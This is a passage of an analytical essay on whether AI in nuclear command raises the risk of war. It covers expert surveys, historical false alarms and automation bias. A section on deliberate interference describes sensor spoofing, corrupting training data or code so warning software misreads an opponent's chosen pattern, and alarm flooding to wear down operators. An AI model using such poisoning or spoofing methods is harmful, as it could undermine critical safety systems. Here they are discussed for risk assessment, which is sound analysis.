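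Whether users ever reach calibration probably depends on the task. A maintenance crew that checks 1,000 predictions a year and finds 5 percent of them wrong knows the error rate to within about 1.4 percentage points, so it could reach calibration within a few years. A warning officer may serve a whole career without seeing a real nuclear attack, and so never learn how often the software would miss one. Officers who have learned how one program behaves may also have to start again when it is replaced.

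### Insecure states and autocracies

Horowitz also claims that the less confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the more likely it is to accept dangerous uses of AI. Automated retaliation, for example, is most useful to a state that could not otherwise guarantee a response. He thinks this may explain why senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear functions, and why North Korea, or even Pakistan, might find automation more tempting.

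Horowitz also claims that autocracies may accept more risk, because leaders who distrust their officers want fewer people between themselves and a launch. But autocrats also dislike giving up power, so he expects that they may at first be sceptical of AI. Many protect themselves against coups by maintaining rival armed organisations, which conflicts with putting everything under one automated system. He thinks communist regimes such as China's are less inclined to maintain rival forces, and so may be more attracted to centralised control through AI.

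Horowitz notes that countries worried about their second-strike capability may be less willing to sign an agreement on human control. If these countries are also more likely to automate, such agreements would have less effect, because the states that sign most readily would be those least likely to automate anyway.

The existing evidence cannot distinguish between the two claims. Russia and North Korea are autocracies that, in Horowitz's view, have reasons to feel insecure, while the United States is a democracy with a large, survivable arsenal. The Soviet Perimeter system fits either claim because it was a product of both distrust and fear of losing the ability to retaliate. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and most of them keep the relevant facts secret.

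China could provide the best test. If its growing arsenal makes its second-strike capability more secure and it still hands more nuclear functions to AI, regime type would look more important. If it instead becomes more cautious, that would support the claim about second-strike capability. A democracy that discovered that a rival could track its submarines would provide the opposite test. In either case, researchers would have to measure how secure the state feels without using its interest in AI as evidence, or the argument would be circular.

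The three-period model is easier to test, and testing it doesn't require access to a nuclear command post. Researchers could ask the operators of a conventional air-defence or image-analysis system every few months how accurate they think it is, and compare their answers with its record. The results would support the model if operators first overestimated the system, then underestimated it, and finally judged it about right. They would count against the model if the errors came in no particular order, or if overconfidence returned with every new version of the system.

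## How experts' judgments differ and what assumptions divide them

Researchers who lack operational records have asked experts for their judgments through workshops, surveys and forecasts. Workshops are useful for producing arguments and scenarios, but finding out how common an opinion is requires a survey with a good sample, not a dozen or two invited guests. Forecasters give probabilities, which can reveal that two people who both call the risk "serious" mean different things, such as 1 percent and 20 percent.

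### RAND's workshops and the three camps

Geist and Lohn based their 2018 study on three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017 about how AI might affect nuclear security by 2040.

The first workshop, in Santa Monica, had 16 participants, many of them RAND's own researchers. They started from politics, on the premise that the future world order is easier to predict than AI. RAND gave them four scenarios: Russia gains a large nuclear advantage after New START collapses, China reaches parity with the United States and Russia, Pakistan uses tactical nuclear weapons to drive out an Indian invasion, and a collapsing North Korea attacks its neighbours. The participants worked out each country's weapons and sensors, then looked for uses of AI that its government might want. They seemed to agree that advanced AI would probably destabilise a standoff, though they also suggested that every destabilising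 technology has a stabilising counter. RAND's choice of scenarios in which conflicts between nuclear powers got worse may have influenced this result.

The second workshop, in San Francisco, had 19 participants. Seven worked in AI, five in national security, three in both and four in neither. The participants disagreed about whether AI could track an enemy's missile launchers. They also disagreed about AI advice in a nuclear crisis. Some wanted strict human control, and others called that unrealistic.

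The third, in Arlington, brought together 15 people, including officials from the US Army, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the State Department. They saw many vulnerabilities in America's plans to modernise its nuclear forces but no obviously better alternative. Most doubted that arms control could or should cover AI itself, and many thought this would be impossible or would require unacceptable measures, such as interning AI researchers.

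Participants across the workshops agreed that AI could seriously undermine nuclear stability by 2040, but they disagreed about how and why, even within the same profession. Age seemed to matter more than profession on one point, with older participants finding it harder to imagine letting a computer influence decisions about nuclear war, though Geist and Lohn offer this only as an anecdote.

Geist and Lohn sorted the experts' opinions into three camps. Complacents think the tasks that would upset the nuclear balance will still be too hard for AI in 2040. They tend to think that judging escalation requires such broad reasoning that a computer could beat people at it only if it could beat them at thinking in general. Alarmists expect AI to upset the balance, or expect rivals to believe that it will. Some would never trust an algorithm with any part of a nuclear decision, and a few remembered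 how inept earlier attempts to write such algorithms were. Subversionists focus on how an enemy could compromise the AI by hacking it, corrupting its training data or feeding it misleading inputs.

Subversionists, who believe machine learning is easy to deceive, can end up on either side of the debate, depending on which use of AI they consider. If a country is sure it can fool the software tracking its launchers, it has less reason to fear a first strike, which lowers the risk of war, but an attacker who is sure of fooling the software that warns of a strike has less reason to hold back, which raises it.

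Complacents and Alarmists can both believe that AI will work badly in a nuclear crisis, but they disagree about how governments will act. Complacents expect governments not to deploy such a system, while Alarmists expect that one of them will deploy it anyway, or that a rival will panic at the possibility.

### Meetings in Europe, Asia and Washington

For their 2020 report, Boulanin and colleagues held regional workshops in Sweden, China and Sri Lanka and a final one in New York. This method was better suited to finding out how views of the same technology differ between countries. A later workshop in Stockholm brought together diplomats and experts from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, who spent two days discussing three scenarios of how AI might affect nuclear escalation. SIPRI's announcement of the event does not include their conclusions.

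The Federation of American Scientists' Washington roundtable brought together 60-odd participants from government, think tanks, universities, industry and philanthropy. It left open whether integrating AI into nuclear forces raises or lowers the risk of nuclear war. Participants disliked dividing opinion into pro-AI and anti-AI, and their most consistent worry was speed. They also said that policymakers often don't know what current models can do and that AI developers often don't know how nuclear forces operate.

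The organisers had sent participants Austin Long's paper beforehand, and five of the eight uses of AI that the roundtable listed match the paper's five command functions. Those functions are standard, so the overlap may mean little. Still, people are likely to decide that the risk depends on the use after a day spent sorting uses of AI, and to see danger after a day spent on worsening conflicts.

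### What the surveys measured

For *Emerging technology and nuclear security* (2021), Onderco and Zutt surveyed 85 experts and interviewed 14 decision-makers. They concluded that emerging technologies increase nuclear risk but can also create opportunities for disarmament. They had given a talk to VCDNP, a Vienna research centre, in October 2020. According to VCDNP's account of it, also titled *Emerging Technology and Nuclear Security*, the technologies were cyber, AI and hypersonic weapons. The vast majority of respondents called all three destabilising and ranked hypersonic weapons as the most disruptive. VCDNP gives the sample as 427 experts. Perhaps the researchers invited 427 people and 85 replied, a response rate of 20 percent. According to Jaeck, whose research builds on theirs, the experts came primarily from the West.

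The best estimates come from *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Forecasting Research Institute. Williams and colleagues asked for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median answer was 5 percent among 110 nuclear experts, 1 percent among 41 "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of predicting political events), and 10 percent among 401 members of the public.

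One of six policies that might reduce the risk would have the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain jointly develop a way to assess AI models in nuclear command and agree to a moratorium on high-risk ones. The median expert thought this would cut the risk of catastrophe by 20 percent, and the median superforecaster thought it would cut it by 7 percent. Experts rated it about as effective as having every nuclear-armed state review its own forces for ways a war could start by mistake, and slightly less effective than a secure crisis communications network. They gave it a 20 percent chance of adoption, and superforecasters gave it 9 percent.

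No expert or superforecaster in the analysis thought that banning "high-risk" AI models would increase the risk. This agreement is limited evidence because calling the models "high-risk" partly presupposes the answer. Respondents also did not estimate how AI would affect the risk if it improved warning or maintenance, so their answers can't be used to calculate its net effect.

Experts saw a 1.3 percent chance that a government would use a nuclear weapon by 2030 because it wrongly believed it was under attack, slightly above the 1 percent they gave a deliberate attack. Superforecasters thought a mistaken attack much less likely than a deliberate one, at 0.1 percent and 0.5 percent. They would therefore expect less benefit from better warning software, and less harm from worse software, than experts would. The median participant said their forecast of catastrophe would not change if missile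 submarines became easier to detect. This fits poorly with the theory that exposed forces invite a first strike, although many participants did expect the change to raise or lower the risk.

The experts disagreed far more about the basic risk than about AI's effect on it. The middle half of their forecasts ran from 1 percent to 18.5 percent. An expert at the top of that range could cut their forecast by the full 20 percent and still put the risk almost 15 times higher than an expert at the bottom.

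Two other projects address related questions. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes a pilot study of how far skilled forecasters and subject experts agree on the probability of nuclear use and escalation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* asks whether the United States or China will have put an artificial neural network into its nuclear command system before 2028, based on public information available in 2038. The ten-year delay allows time for secret adoption to become known. The answer would show whether a state had adopted AI, but not the consequences.

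The same institute released a survey of 111 national security practitioners in September 2026. According to *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, more than half put the risk of a catastrophe from humans losing control of AI at or above the level they considered acceptable, and most expected AGI-like systems within a few years. These answers concern AI catastrophe in general.

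None of the figures above isolates the effect of AI on the probability of nuclear war. Even to measure expert opinion about that effect, researchers would have to ask experts to estimate the probability twice, once with AI in nuclear forces and once without, holding everything else constant.

### Six assumptions

Most of the disagreement stems from differences over six assumptions. The table below shows a typical set of views for each position, though few writers hold every view in their column.

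| Assumption | AI lowers the risk | AI raises the risk | AI changes little | It depends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human performance | Poor under pressure | Good at doubting machines | Good enough already | Varies by job |
| Reliability of AI | High after testing | Low in a real crisis | Too low for adoption | High for maintenance, uncertain for warning |
| Use of saved time | Leaders check and think | Commanders act sooner | Politics sets the pace | Depends on doctrine |
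| Survivability of forces | Remains secure | Falls, or seems to | Remains secure | Weaker for small arsenals |
| State prudence | Governments test carefully | Competition defeats caution | Governments refuse dangerous uses | Varies by state |
| Pace of AI progress | AI matures before a crisis | Adoption outruns testing | Slow | Risk changes over time |

Changing one assumption can change the conclusion. Suppose an analyst starts from the earlier example of a state with silo missiles, where the annual risk of accidental war was 0.05 percent (a 5 percent chance of a serious false alarm, with a launch in 1 case in 100). The analyst then adds 0.05 percent for preemptive war, for a total of 0.1 percent. If AI halves the number of false alarms and changes nothing else, the total falls to 0.075 percent, so the analyst concludes that AI lowers the risk.

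Each later row of the next table changes one of the analyst's assumptions and keeps the rest. All the figures are invented.

| What the analyst now assumes | Annual risk without AI | Annual risk with AI | New position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 0.1% | 0.075% | Lowers |
| Human performance: leaders launch after only 1 false alarm in 10,000 | 0.0505% | 0.0503% | Changes little |
| Reliability: AI doubles the false alarms | 0.1% | 0.15% | Raises |
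| Saved time: leaders act sooner and launch after 3 in 100 | 0.1% | 0.125% | Raises |
| Survivability: AI tracking doubles the risk of preemptive war | 0.1% | 0.125% | Raises |
| State prudence: the government keeps AI out of warning | 0.1% | 0.1% | Changes little |
| Pace: AI doubles false alarms for ten years, then halves them | 0.1% | 0.15%, then 0.075% | Raises, then lowers |

If governments are cautious, both optimists and pessimists about AI move towards "changes little", because a government that keeps AI out of warning systems avoids its errors but also gives up its benefits. In the last row, the chance of war over 50 years would be 4.4 percent with AI and 4.9 percent without it, so analysts looking 50 years ahead and ten years ahead would disagree even if they accepted the same figures. Someone who thinks one row describes a country and another row describes its rival will answer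 "it depends".

Experts can also apply the same assumption to different stages of a nuclear decision. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that political leaders would never hand a nuclear decision to a machine or follow one against their own judgment, since they wouldn't let one choose a Supreme Court nominee. This is plausible for the decision itself, but NTI's *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, for which the Nuclear Threat Initiative interviewed 32 experts, grew out of a concern closer to Shanahan's, about the information that reaches leaders before they decide.

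### Who answers, and who pays

Geist and Lohn admit that their participants were probably more interested in AI safety than most people in their fields, so the workshops may have underrepresented Complacents. Inkstick's *When Emerging Technology and Nuclear Weapons Collide* argues more broadly that risk-averse experts and inflated assessments of risk reinforce each other. That suspicion is reasonable, but showing that the assessments are inflated would require knowing the true risk.

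Williams and colleagues recruited mostly academics and think-tank staff, with few participants from eastern Europe or East Asia, and offered the survey only in English. Experts with government affiliations tended to give lower forecasts of catastrophe, and those from advocacy groups higher ones, although the differences were not statistically significant. A sample with more serving officers might have produced a lower median forecast.

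The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, funded the Washington roundtable and supported the survey of 111 practitioners. Open Philanthropy, which is also concerned with catastrophic risks, supported the forecasting study. RAND paid for its work with donations and its own income, and the Carnegie Corporation of New York paid for the Stockholm workshop. This doesn't show that any funder changed a result, but funders do influence which questions researchers ask.

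The field is also small, and agreement between projects is weaker evidence than it looks when the same people shape them. Jon Wolfsthal, for example, was one of the experts Williams and colleagues interviewed to help design their survey, and he also led the program behind the Washington roundtable.

Experts get little feedback that could correct them. In 2005, 79 national security specialists gave a median 20 percent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. None occurred, but that doesn't show the forecast was wrong, because it also implied an 80 percent chance of no attack. Most evidence that some people forecast better than others comes from questions that resolve within six months, and nobody can fully score the 2045 forecasts until 2045. Officers who use AI in nuclear forces could at least report how often it is wrong, but secrecy keeps most of what they know out of workshops and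 surveys.

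## Human error in nuclear operations as the baseline

Anyone who claims that AI would make fewer mistakes than people do in nuclear forces needs to know how many mistakes people and existing machines make there now. Part of the record of these mistakes is public, mostly for the United States.

American nuclear forces follow what *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) calls the always/never rule. The weapons must always work as ordered and must never be usable without the president's authorisation. Errors can break either half of the rule, the "always" if a launch crew doesn't know its job and the "never" if there is a false alarm.

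### American false alarms in 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a huge Soviet missile attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports that the same warning appeared at three other command posts and had the pattern of an all-out attack on American command centres, bombers and missiles. Bomber crews went to their planes, and at least ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, without the president. After six minutes the satellites had still not confirmed any launch, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, and leaders decided against retaliating.

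Press reports blamed someone who had loaded the wrong training tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, calls this a distortion. Software simulating an attack, which NORAD was using to test its computers, got into the live display, and NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. NORAD then acquired a separate test facility for $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). (GAO, then the General Accounting Office, audits the government for Congress.)

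Early on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. NORAD said it had no sign of a launch, but Strategic Air Command still ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the incident and, in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), traced the false numbers to a faulty chip. To check that its lines to other command posts were working, NORAD constantly sent them filler messages that looked like attack warnings, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. The chip changed some of the zeros to 2s at random.

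Officers realised within minutes that the data were false. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical sequence, and displays at different command posts showed different attacks. Three days later, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The false alarm happened again, and the bomber crews started their engines a second time.

### Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

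Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker that had to validate such warnings. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think that the sun, the satellite and an American missile base in Montana had lined up so that high clouds reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors. The satellite system had entered service only that year. According to RFE/RL, a program that should have filtered out such reflections failed.

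Petrov decided that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that he distrusted the satellites and that the more reliable ground radars showed nothing unusual. He was right that the alarm was false, but his main reason, the small number of missiles, would have led him to dismiss a small real attack, such as a few missiles aimed at Soviet command posts. A programmer could have written that reason into the software as a rule, though his doubts about a new system would have been much harder to program.

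Horowitz writes that nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine. This may overstate Petrov's role. Forden and colleagues think the warnings may have gone to the Soviet General Staff automatically, because Petrov remembered its officers calling him for information. If so, other people would still have had to decide whether to launch, and radar data would have reached them within minutes.

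On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators saw a rocket rise from Norway on a path like that of a missile launched from an American submarine. It was a research rocket for studying the northern lights. The radar and its operators had worked properly, but Norway's advance notice to Russia had not been passed on to the radar crews. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes, tracking showed that the rocket wasn't heading for Russia.

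### Mistakes with weapons and crews

In August 2007, a crew at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded a B-52 with 12 cruise missiles bound for retirement, six of which still carried nuclear warheads. Several people skipped checks that would have revealed this, and the bomber flew to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. A ground crew there noticed the warheads about 36 hours after the loading. Until then, nobody guarded them as nuclear weapons. The US military also mistakenly shipped nose-cone assemblies for nuclear missiles to Taiwan in 2006 and didn't discover the error until 2008.

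The Air Force disclosed in January 2014 that missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on monthly proficiency tests, some by texting answers. It eventually implicated about 90 of them. Investigators had found the cheating while looking into illegal drugs. The pass mark was 90 percent, but many officers believed that their careers depended on scoring 100, so the cheating doesn't show that they were unable to do the job. But their commanders couldn't use the scores to judge whether they were competent.

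On 9 March 2022, an Indian crew accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile, which crashed about 120 kilometres inside Pakistan. India first blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance. In August, it dismissed three air force officers after an inquiry found that people had not followed standard procedures. The BrahMos is mainly a conventional weapon, but Pakistan could not have verified what warhead the missile carried while it was in flight.

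| Case | What went wrong | Source of error | What caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, 1979 | Simulated attack entered the live display | Procedure and machine | Officers checked the sensors |
| NORAD, 1980 | Chip inserted false missile counts | Machine | Officers compared displays and sensors |
| Soviet satellite, 1983 | Sensors mistook sunlight for missiles | Machine | Petrov's judgment |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Notice didn't reach radar crews | Procedure | Operators tracked the rocket |
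| Minot to Barksdale, 2007 | Crews skipped warhead checks | Person and procedure | Ground crew, about 36 hours later |
| Malmstrom, disclosed 2014 | Officers shared test answers | Person | An unrelated drug investigation |
| India, 2022 | Crew fired a missile during maintenance | Person and procedure | Nothing; the missile crashed |

People were at fault in the last three cases, which concern handling, training and maintenance. In the four warning cases, a machine or a procedure produced the alarm and people recognised it as false, usually because they could check another sensor. Counting only human mistakes therefore overstates what a government would gain by replacing people.

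Suppose a warning system produces 2.5 false alarms a year and officers fail to catch 1 in 1,000. (All these figures are invented.) A false alarm then gets past the officers about once in 400 years. Now suppose an AI system cuts the false alarms to one every two years, but replaces the officers with an automatic check that misses 1 in 100. A false alarm then gets through about once in 200 years, twice as often as before, even though the system produces only a fifth as many.

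Adding the AI and keeping the officers works best in this example, letting a false alarm through once in 2,000 years. But this assumes that the officers stay as alert as before. If they come to trust the AI and miss 5 false alarms in 1,000, the risk returns to its original level.

The record seems to offer more support for AI in weapons handling. At Minot, an inventory program that blocked a missile's release until someone had scanned its warhead status might have prevented the flight, although ordinary software could do this too. In India's case, a physical interlock might have been enough.

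### What the available rates measure

When NORAD and the other command posts received a possible sign of attack, they held one of three kinds of conference. In a missile display conference, duty officers evaluated the sign. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would have included the president. Hart and Goldwater published how many conferences of each kind were held over an 18-month period.

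| Type of conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Officers thus evaluated a possible threat about twice a week, and warnings went to more senior people about once every four or five months. Two of the four threat assessments were the false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980. A third followed a Soviet training exercise in which one of four real missiles seemed at first to be on an unusual path.

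The remaining incident, on 3 October 1979, began when a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile launch. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, received a report that a submarine off Oregon had launched a missile. Odom later said he had wondered how to use the four or five minutes left.

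These counts are not error rates, because most of the routine conferences dealt with real heat sources or changes to the sensors. The daily number of conferences nearly tripled between 1979 and the first half of 1980, which could reflect more activity, more sensitive equipment or a greater willingness to confer. The counts also omit most computer faults, which NORAD did not record before June 1980. Its spokesmen could only say that such faults might happen two or three times a year.

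The closest thing to a rate for people comes from the Personnel Reliability Program, through which the US military screens and monitors everyone who works with nuclear weapons. Defense Department figures for the mid-1970s show about 5,000 removals a year among roughly 120,000 people, about 4 percent, for reasons that included drug and alcohol abuse. Those removed weren't necessarily dangerous, and a stricter program removes more people but may leave a more reliable force. The officers at Malmstrom had passed this screening, so it evidently doesn't catch everything.

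A comparison with AI would need the number of errors per task, their severity, and the share caught in time, but neither set of figures gives these.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

Scholars of organisations disagree about whether good management can keep such errors from becoming disasters. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways the designers didn't foresee and are tightly coupled, meaning that one event leads to the next too quickly for anyone to intervene. Adding a safety device may not help, because it creates more interactions.

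The political scientist Scott Sagan examined nuclear weapons accidents in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), including the 1968 crash of a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs near Thule, Greenland. The Air Force kept a bomber circling the early-warning radar there so that Washington could tell an attack on the radar from a broken communications link. If the plane had hit the radar, the crash could have looked to Washington like an attack, which is the kind of false alarm the flights were meant to prevent.

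The opposing school grew out of studies of aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant by Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others at the University of California, Berkeley. The researchers found that some organisations run dangerous technology for years with very few serious accidents. Leaders in these organisations put safety first, staff train constantly and check each other's work, and even junior staff can stop the operation if they see a problem.

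The alarm of 3 June 1980 supports both schools. The false missile counts travelled in messages meant to make communications more reliable, as Perrow would expect. The duty officer at the Pentagon then called a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. Under the procedure for such conferences, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off, although NORAD had already confirmed that there was no threat. But officers had separate sensor data and the training to doubt the display, and no bomber took off.

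The evidence from afterwards is also mixed. NORAD changed the format of its line-check messages and installed a display of its outgoing messages, which it previously had no way to see. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer that, under most conditions, he should compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. Even so, GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, a summary of testimony given about four years later, reports that false events had not stopped. The National Security Archive notes that Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a critic of nuclear alert policy, wrote that failures continued after 1980 but didn't trigger alert measures. Perrow's followers can cite the continuing failures, and the Berkeley school can cite how well people contained them.

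Sagan also argued that defence officials blame a cheap chip or a careless individual and persuade themselves that the system is foolproof. That criticism seems too harsh on Harold Brown, the defence secretary in 1980, who warned President Jimmy Carter that an unrelated malfunction might cause another false alert. It fits the Soviet case better. Petrov believed that investigators tried to make him a scapegoat for flawed equipment, and his superiors praised him but later reprimanded him over paperwork. An officer who expects such treatment has less reason to overrule a machine.

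If nuclear forces add AI, normal-accident theory predicts fewer errors of the familiar kinds but new errors where systems interact, including in software installed as a safeguard. The high-reliability view predicts that errors will fall over time, provided that the AI works as a separate check, operators practise working without it and nobody is punished for overriding it. To test these predictions, investigators could record whether failures after the first few years were repeats or new combinations of faults, and how far each failure got before someone stopped it. Repeats would suggest that the organisation was failing to learn, while continuing new combinations would support normal-accident theory.

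### Counting near misses

Even official accounts disagree about the number and seriousness of the false alarms in 1979 and 1980. GAO lists five threat assessment conferences because it includes one for the repeat alarm of 6 June 1980, while the senators list four. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memorandum written that day, supports the senators' count because it places the response below the level of a threat assessment conference. The senators concluded that the United States had in no way been close to unleashing nuclear war in June 1980, but GAO told Congress in 1985 that false warnings had brought American forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

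The date of the period's most famous episode is also uncertain. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was about to wake the president with news of 2,200 incoming missiles when he learned that the alarm was false. The National Security Archive dates this episode to 9 November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980.

An unknown number of other cases remain secret. Another false alert, on 28 May 1980, became public only in 2012, and its details were still classified then. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote after the November 1979 alarm that such false alerts were "not a rare occurrence". Much less is public about other nuclear-armed states. The US National Intelligence Council judged in 2006 that accidental use of a Russian weapon was "highly unlikely" while existing safeguards held, but that judgment does not establish a rate.

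Survivorship bias also distorts the record. People appear to have a perfect record as the last safeguard because they have caught every false alarm in time to prevent a nuclear war, but if they had failed once, few people might have survived to study the failure. Eighty years without an accidental nuclear war are also weak evidence of safety, since a wide range of annual risks could have produced the same result.

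The incident-reporting system that the Federation of American Scientists suggests for AI in nuclear forces would help, especially if it also covered errors by people and older machines. Reported errors would probably rise at first, because staff would disclose mistakes they used to keep quiet. A government that started careful reporting in the same year it installed AI could easily blame the AI for that rise, so it would need to start reporting several years before installing the AI.

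## Whether machine learning can be trusted to warn of an attack

In the false alarms described above, officers noticed in time that the warning was wrong. Machine learning might make such alarms rarer, but it makes accidental war less likely only if it stays accurate in a crisis and officers do not come to believe it too readily. Simpler forms of AI already operate in American early-warning sensors, according to the Federation of American Scientists' memo.

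### Training without real attacks

Engineers train a warning classifier by giving it sensor readings labelled "attack" or "no attack" and adjusting it until its answers match the labels. Real launches supply plenty of "no attack" readings, but the "attack" readings must come from simulations, which contain only what the programmers thought to include.

Suppose every simulated attack used to train warning software begins with at least 100 missiles from known silo fields. The software may learn to treat a few missiles from the open sea as harmless. It may also learn to identify attacks by something irrelevant, such as an unnaturally clean background in the simulator's images. It would then score almost perfectly on new simulated attacks, which have the same background, but could miss the first real one.

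Conditions also change after a system is trained. A rival introduces a new rocket, a company starts launching satellites from a new site, a sensor ages, or a conventional war involves many short-range missile launches. Machine-learning systems tend to fail on data unlike their training data, so a good record over ten years of peace is weak evidence of how well a system would work on the first day of a war.

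Engineers can partly guard against the software misjudging unfamiliar readings by making it flag any reading unlike its training data. That would help when an odd reflection appears and no attack is under way. But a real attack would probably look unfamiliar too, so the flag alone would not tell officers whether they were seeing an attack or a false alarm.

Many classifiers report a confidence score that is easy to misread. A score of 99 percent means roughly that the reading resembles the simulated attacks much more than the harmless events. It doesn't mean that an attack is 99 percent likely, because that also depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm.

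### Deliberate interference

Ordinary tests measure how often software fails on untampered readings, but an opponent will look for readings that make it fail. The experts whom Geist and Lohn called Subversionists point out that an opponent could feed false signals to a sensor (spoofing), or corrupt the training data or the code so that the software later misreads a pattern the opponent has chosen. The Federation of American Scientists warns that large models are so opaque that such tampering could spread unnoticed.

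A government planning an attack would want the warning software to miss it. Few governments would want to convince a nuclear-armed rival that missiles were coming, but a third party might, and Horowitz lists third parties among those who could hack or spoof a warning system.

An attacker could also trigger repeated harmless alarms until officers stopped taking them seriously. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a medical machine that kept halting with unexplained error messages. Its operators got used to restarting it dozens or hundreds of times a day, and one restarted it repeatedly during a real malfunction, giving a patient several overdoses.

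Opponents trying to corrupt a nuclear warning system also face difficulties, because they can't rehearse against the real system and a failed attempt could reveal that they were preparing for war. The memo gives no example of anyone doing this, so the size of the danger is a matter of judgment.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even a very accurate system produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Let h be the chance that an attack begins in a given hour, d the chance that the system detects it, and f the chance of a false alarm in an hour without an attack. The probability that an alarm is real is then

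h × d / (h × d + (1 − h) × f).

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack in any given hour is 1 in 10 million, that the system detects 99.9 percent of attacks, and that the chance of a false alarm in an hour without an attack is 1 in 10,000. Over 10 million hours, or about 1,140 years, one would expect one attack and 1,000 false alarms, so only about 0.1 percent of alarms would be real. Better detection would barely raise that share, because the system already catches almost every attack. Reducing false alarms would raise it much more, as would a higher chance of attack.

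| Situation | Chance of attack in an hour | False-alarm rate | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day, original system | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 hours | 0.1 percent |
| Ordinary day, improved system | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million hours | 9 percent |
| Crisis, original system | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 hours | 91 percent |
| Crisis, improved system | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million hours | 99.9 percent |
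| Crisis, original system with ten times the false alarms | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 hours | 50 percent |

An officer would be right to dismiss almost any single alarm from the original system on an ordinary day, but in the crisis the same alarm has a 91 percent chance of being real. That probability would put a leader above every threshold for striking first in the earlier table.

But leaders have to estimate the chance of attack themselves, and they may get it wrong. If a leader believes the chance is 1 in 1,000 per hour when it is really 1 in 100,000, an alarm that seems 91 percent likely to be real is only 9 percent likely to be. Testing the sensor would not reveal this mistake, because the mistake is in the leader's judgment of the enemy.

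### Fewer alarms, but more belief in each one

The risk from false alarms is their frequency multiplied by the chance that people act on one. If officers and leaders acted on 1 in 10,000 false alarms from the original system, it would cause a mistaken launch about once in 11,400 years.

The improved system produces a hundredth as many false alarms. If people become ten times as likely to act on each one, the risk of a mistaken launch still falls tenfold. If they become 100 times as likely, the benefit disappears. If they act on 1 in 20, which is 500 times the previous rate, a mistaken launch happens about once in 2,300 years, and war is more likely than it was with the old system.

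This could happen even if people acted rationally. On an ordinary day, the improvement makes an alarm about 91 times as likely to be real. If people's willingness to act rises in the same proportion, the risk of a mistaken launch falls by only about 9 percent. But it might not rise that much. A government that acted only when nearly certain would still ignore an alarm with a 9 percent chance of being real, and would keep the full benefit of the improvement.

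The improvement helps much more in a crisis. People would already be inclined to believe the original system then, so the better one makes an alarm only about 10 percent more believable, but it cuts the number of false alarms a hundredfold. This is a strong argument for better warning software, but it assumes that the false-alarm rate measured in peacetime holds in the crisis. If unfamiliar conditions brought the rate back up to 1 in 10,000 hours, each false alarm would be more dangerous because officers who had learned to trust the system in peacetime would treat alarms as 99.9 percent reliable when they were only 91 percent reliable.

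### Experiments on trusting machines too much

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the monitoring experiment mentioned earlier. They put 80 student volunteers on a basic flight simulator and gave half of them an automated aid, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment of the same design in detail.

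The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. They had to respond to 100 events, such as a needle entering a red zone. The aid announced events and recommended what to do, but it failed to announce six of them and gave wrong instructions for six others. The experimenters had told its users that it could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

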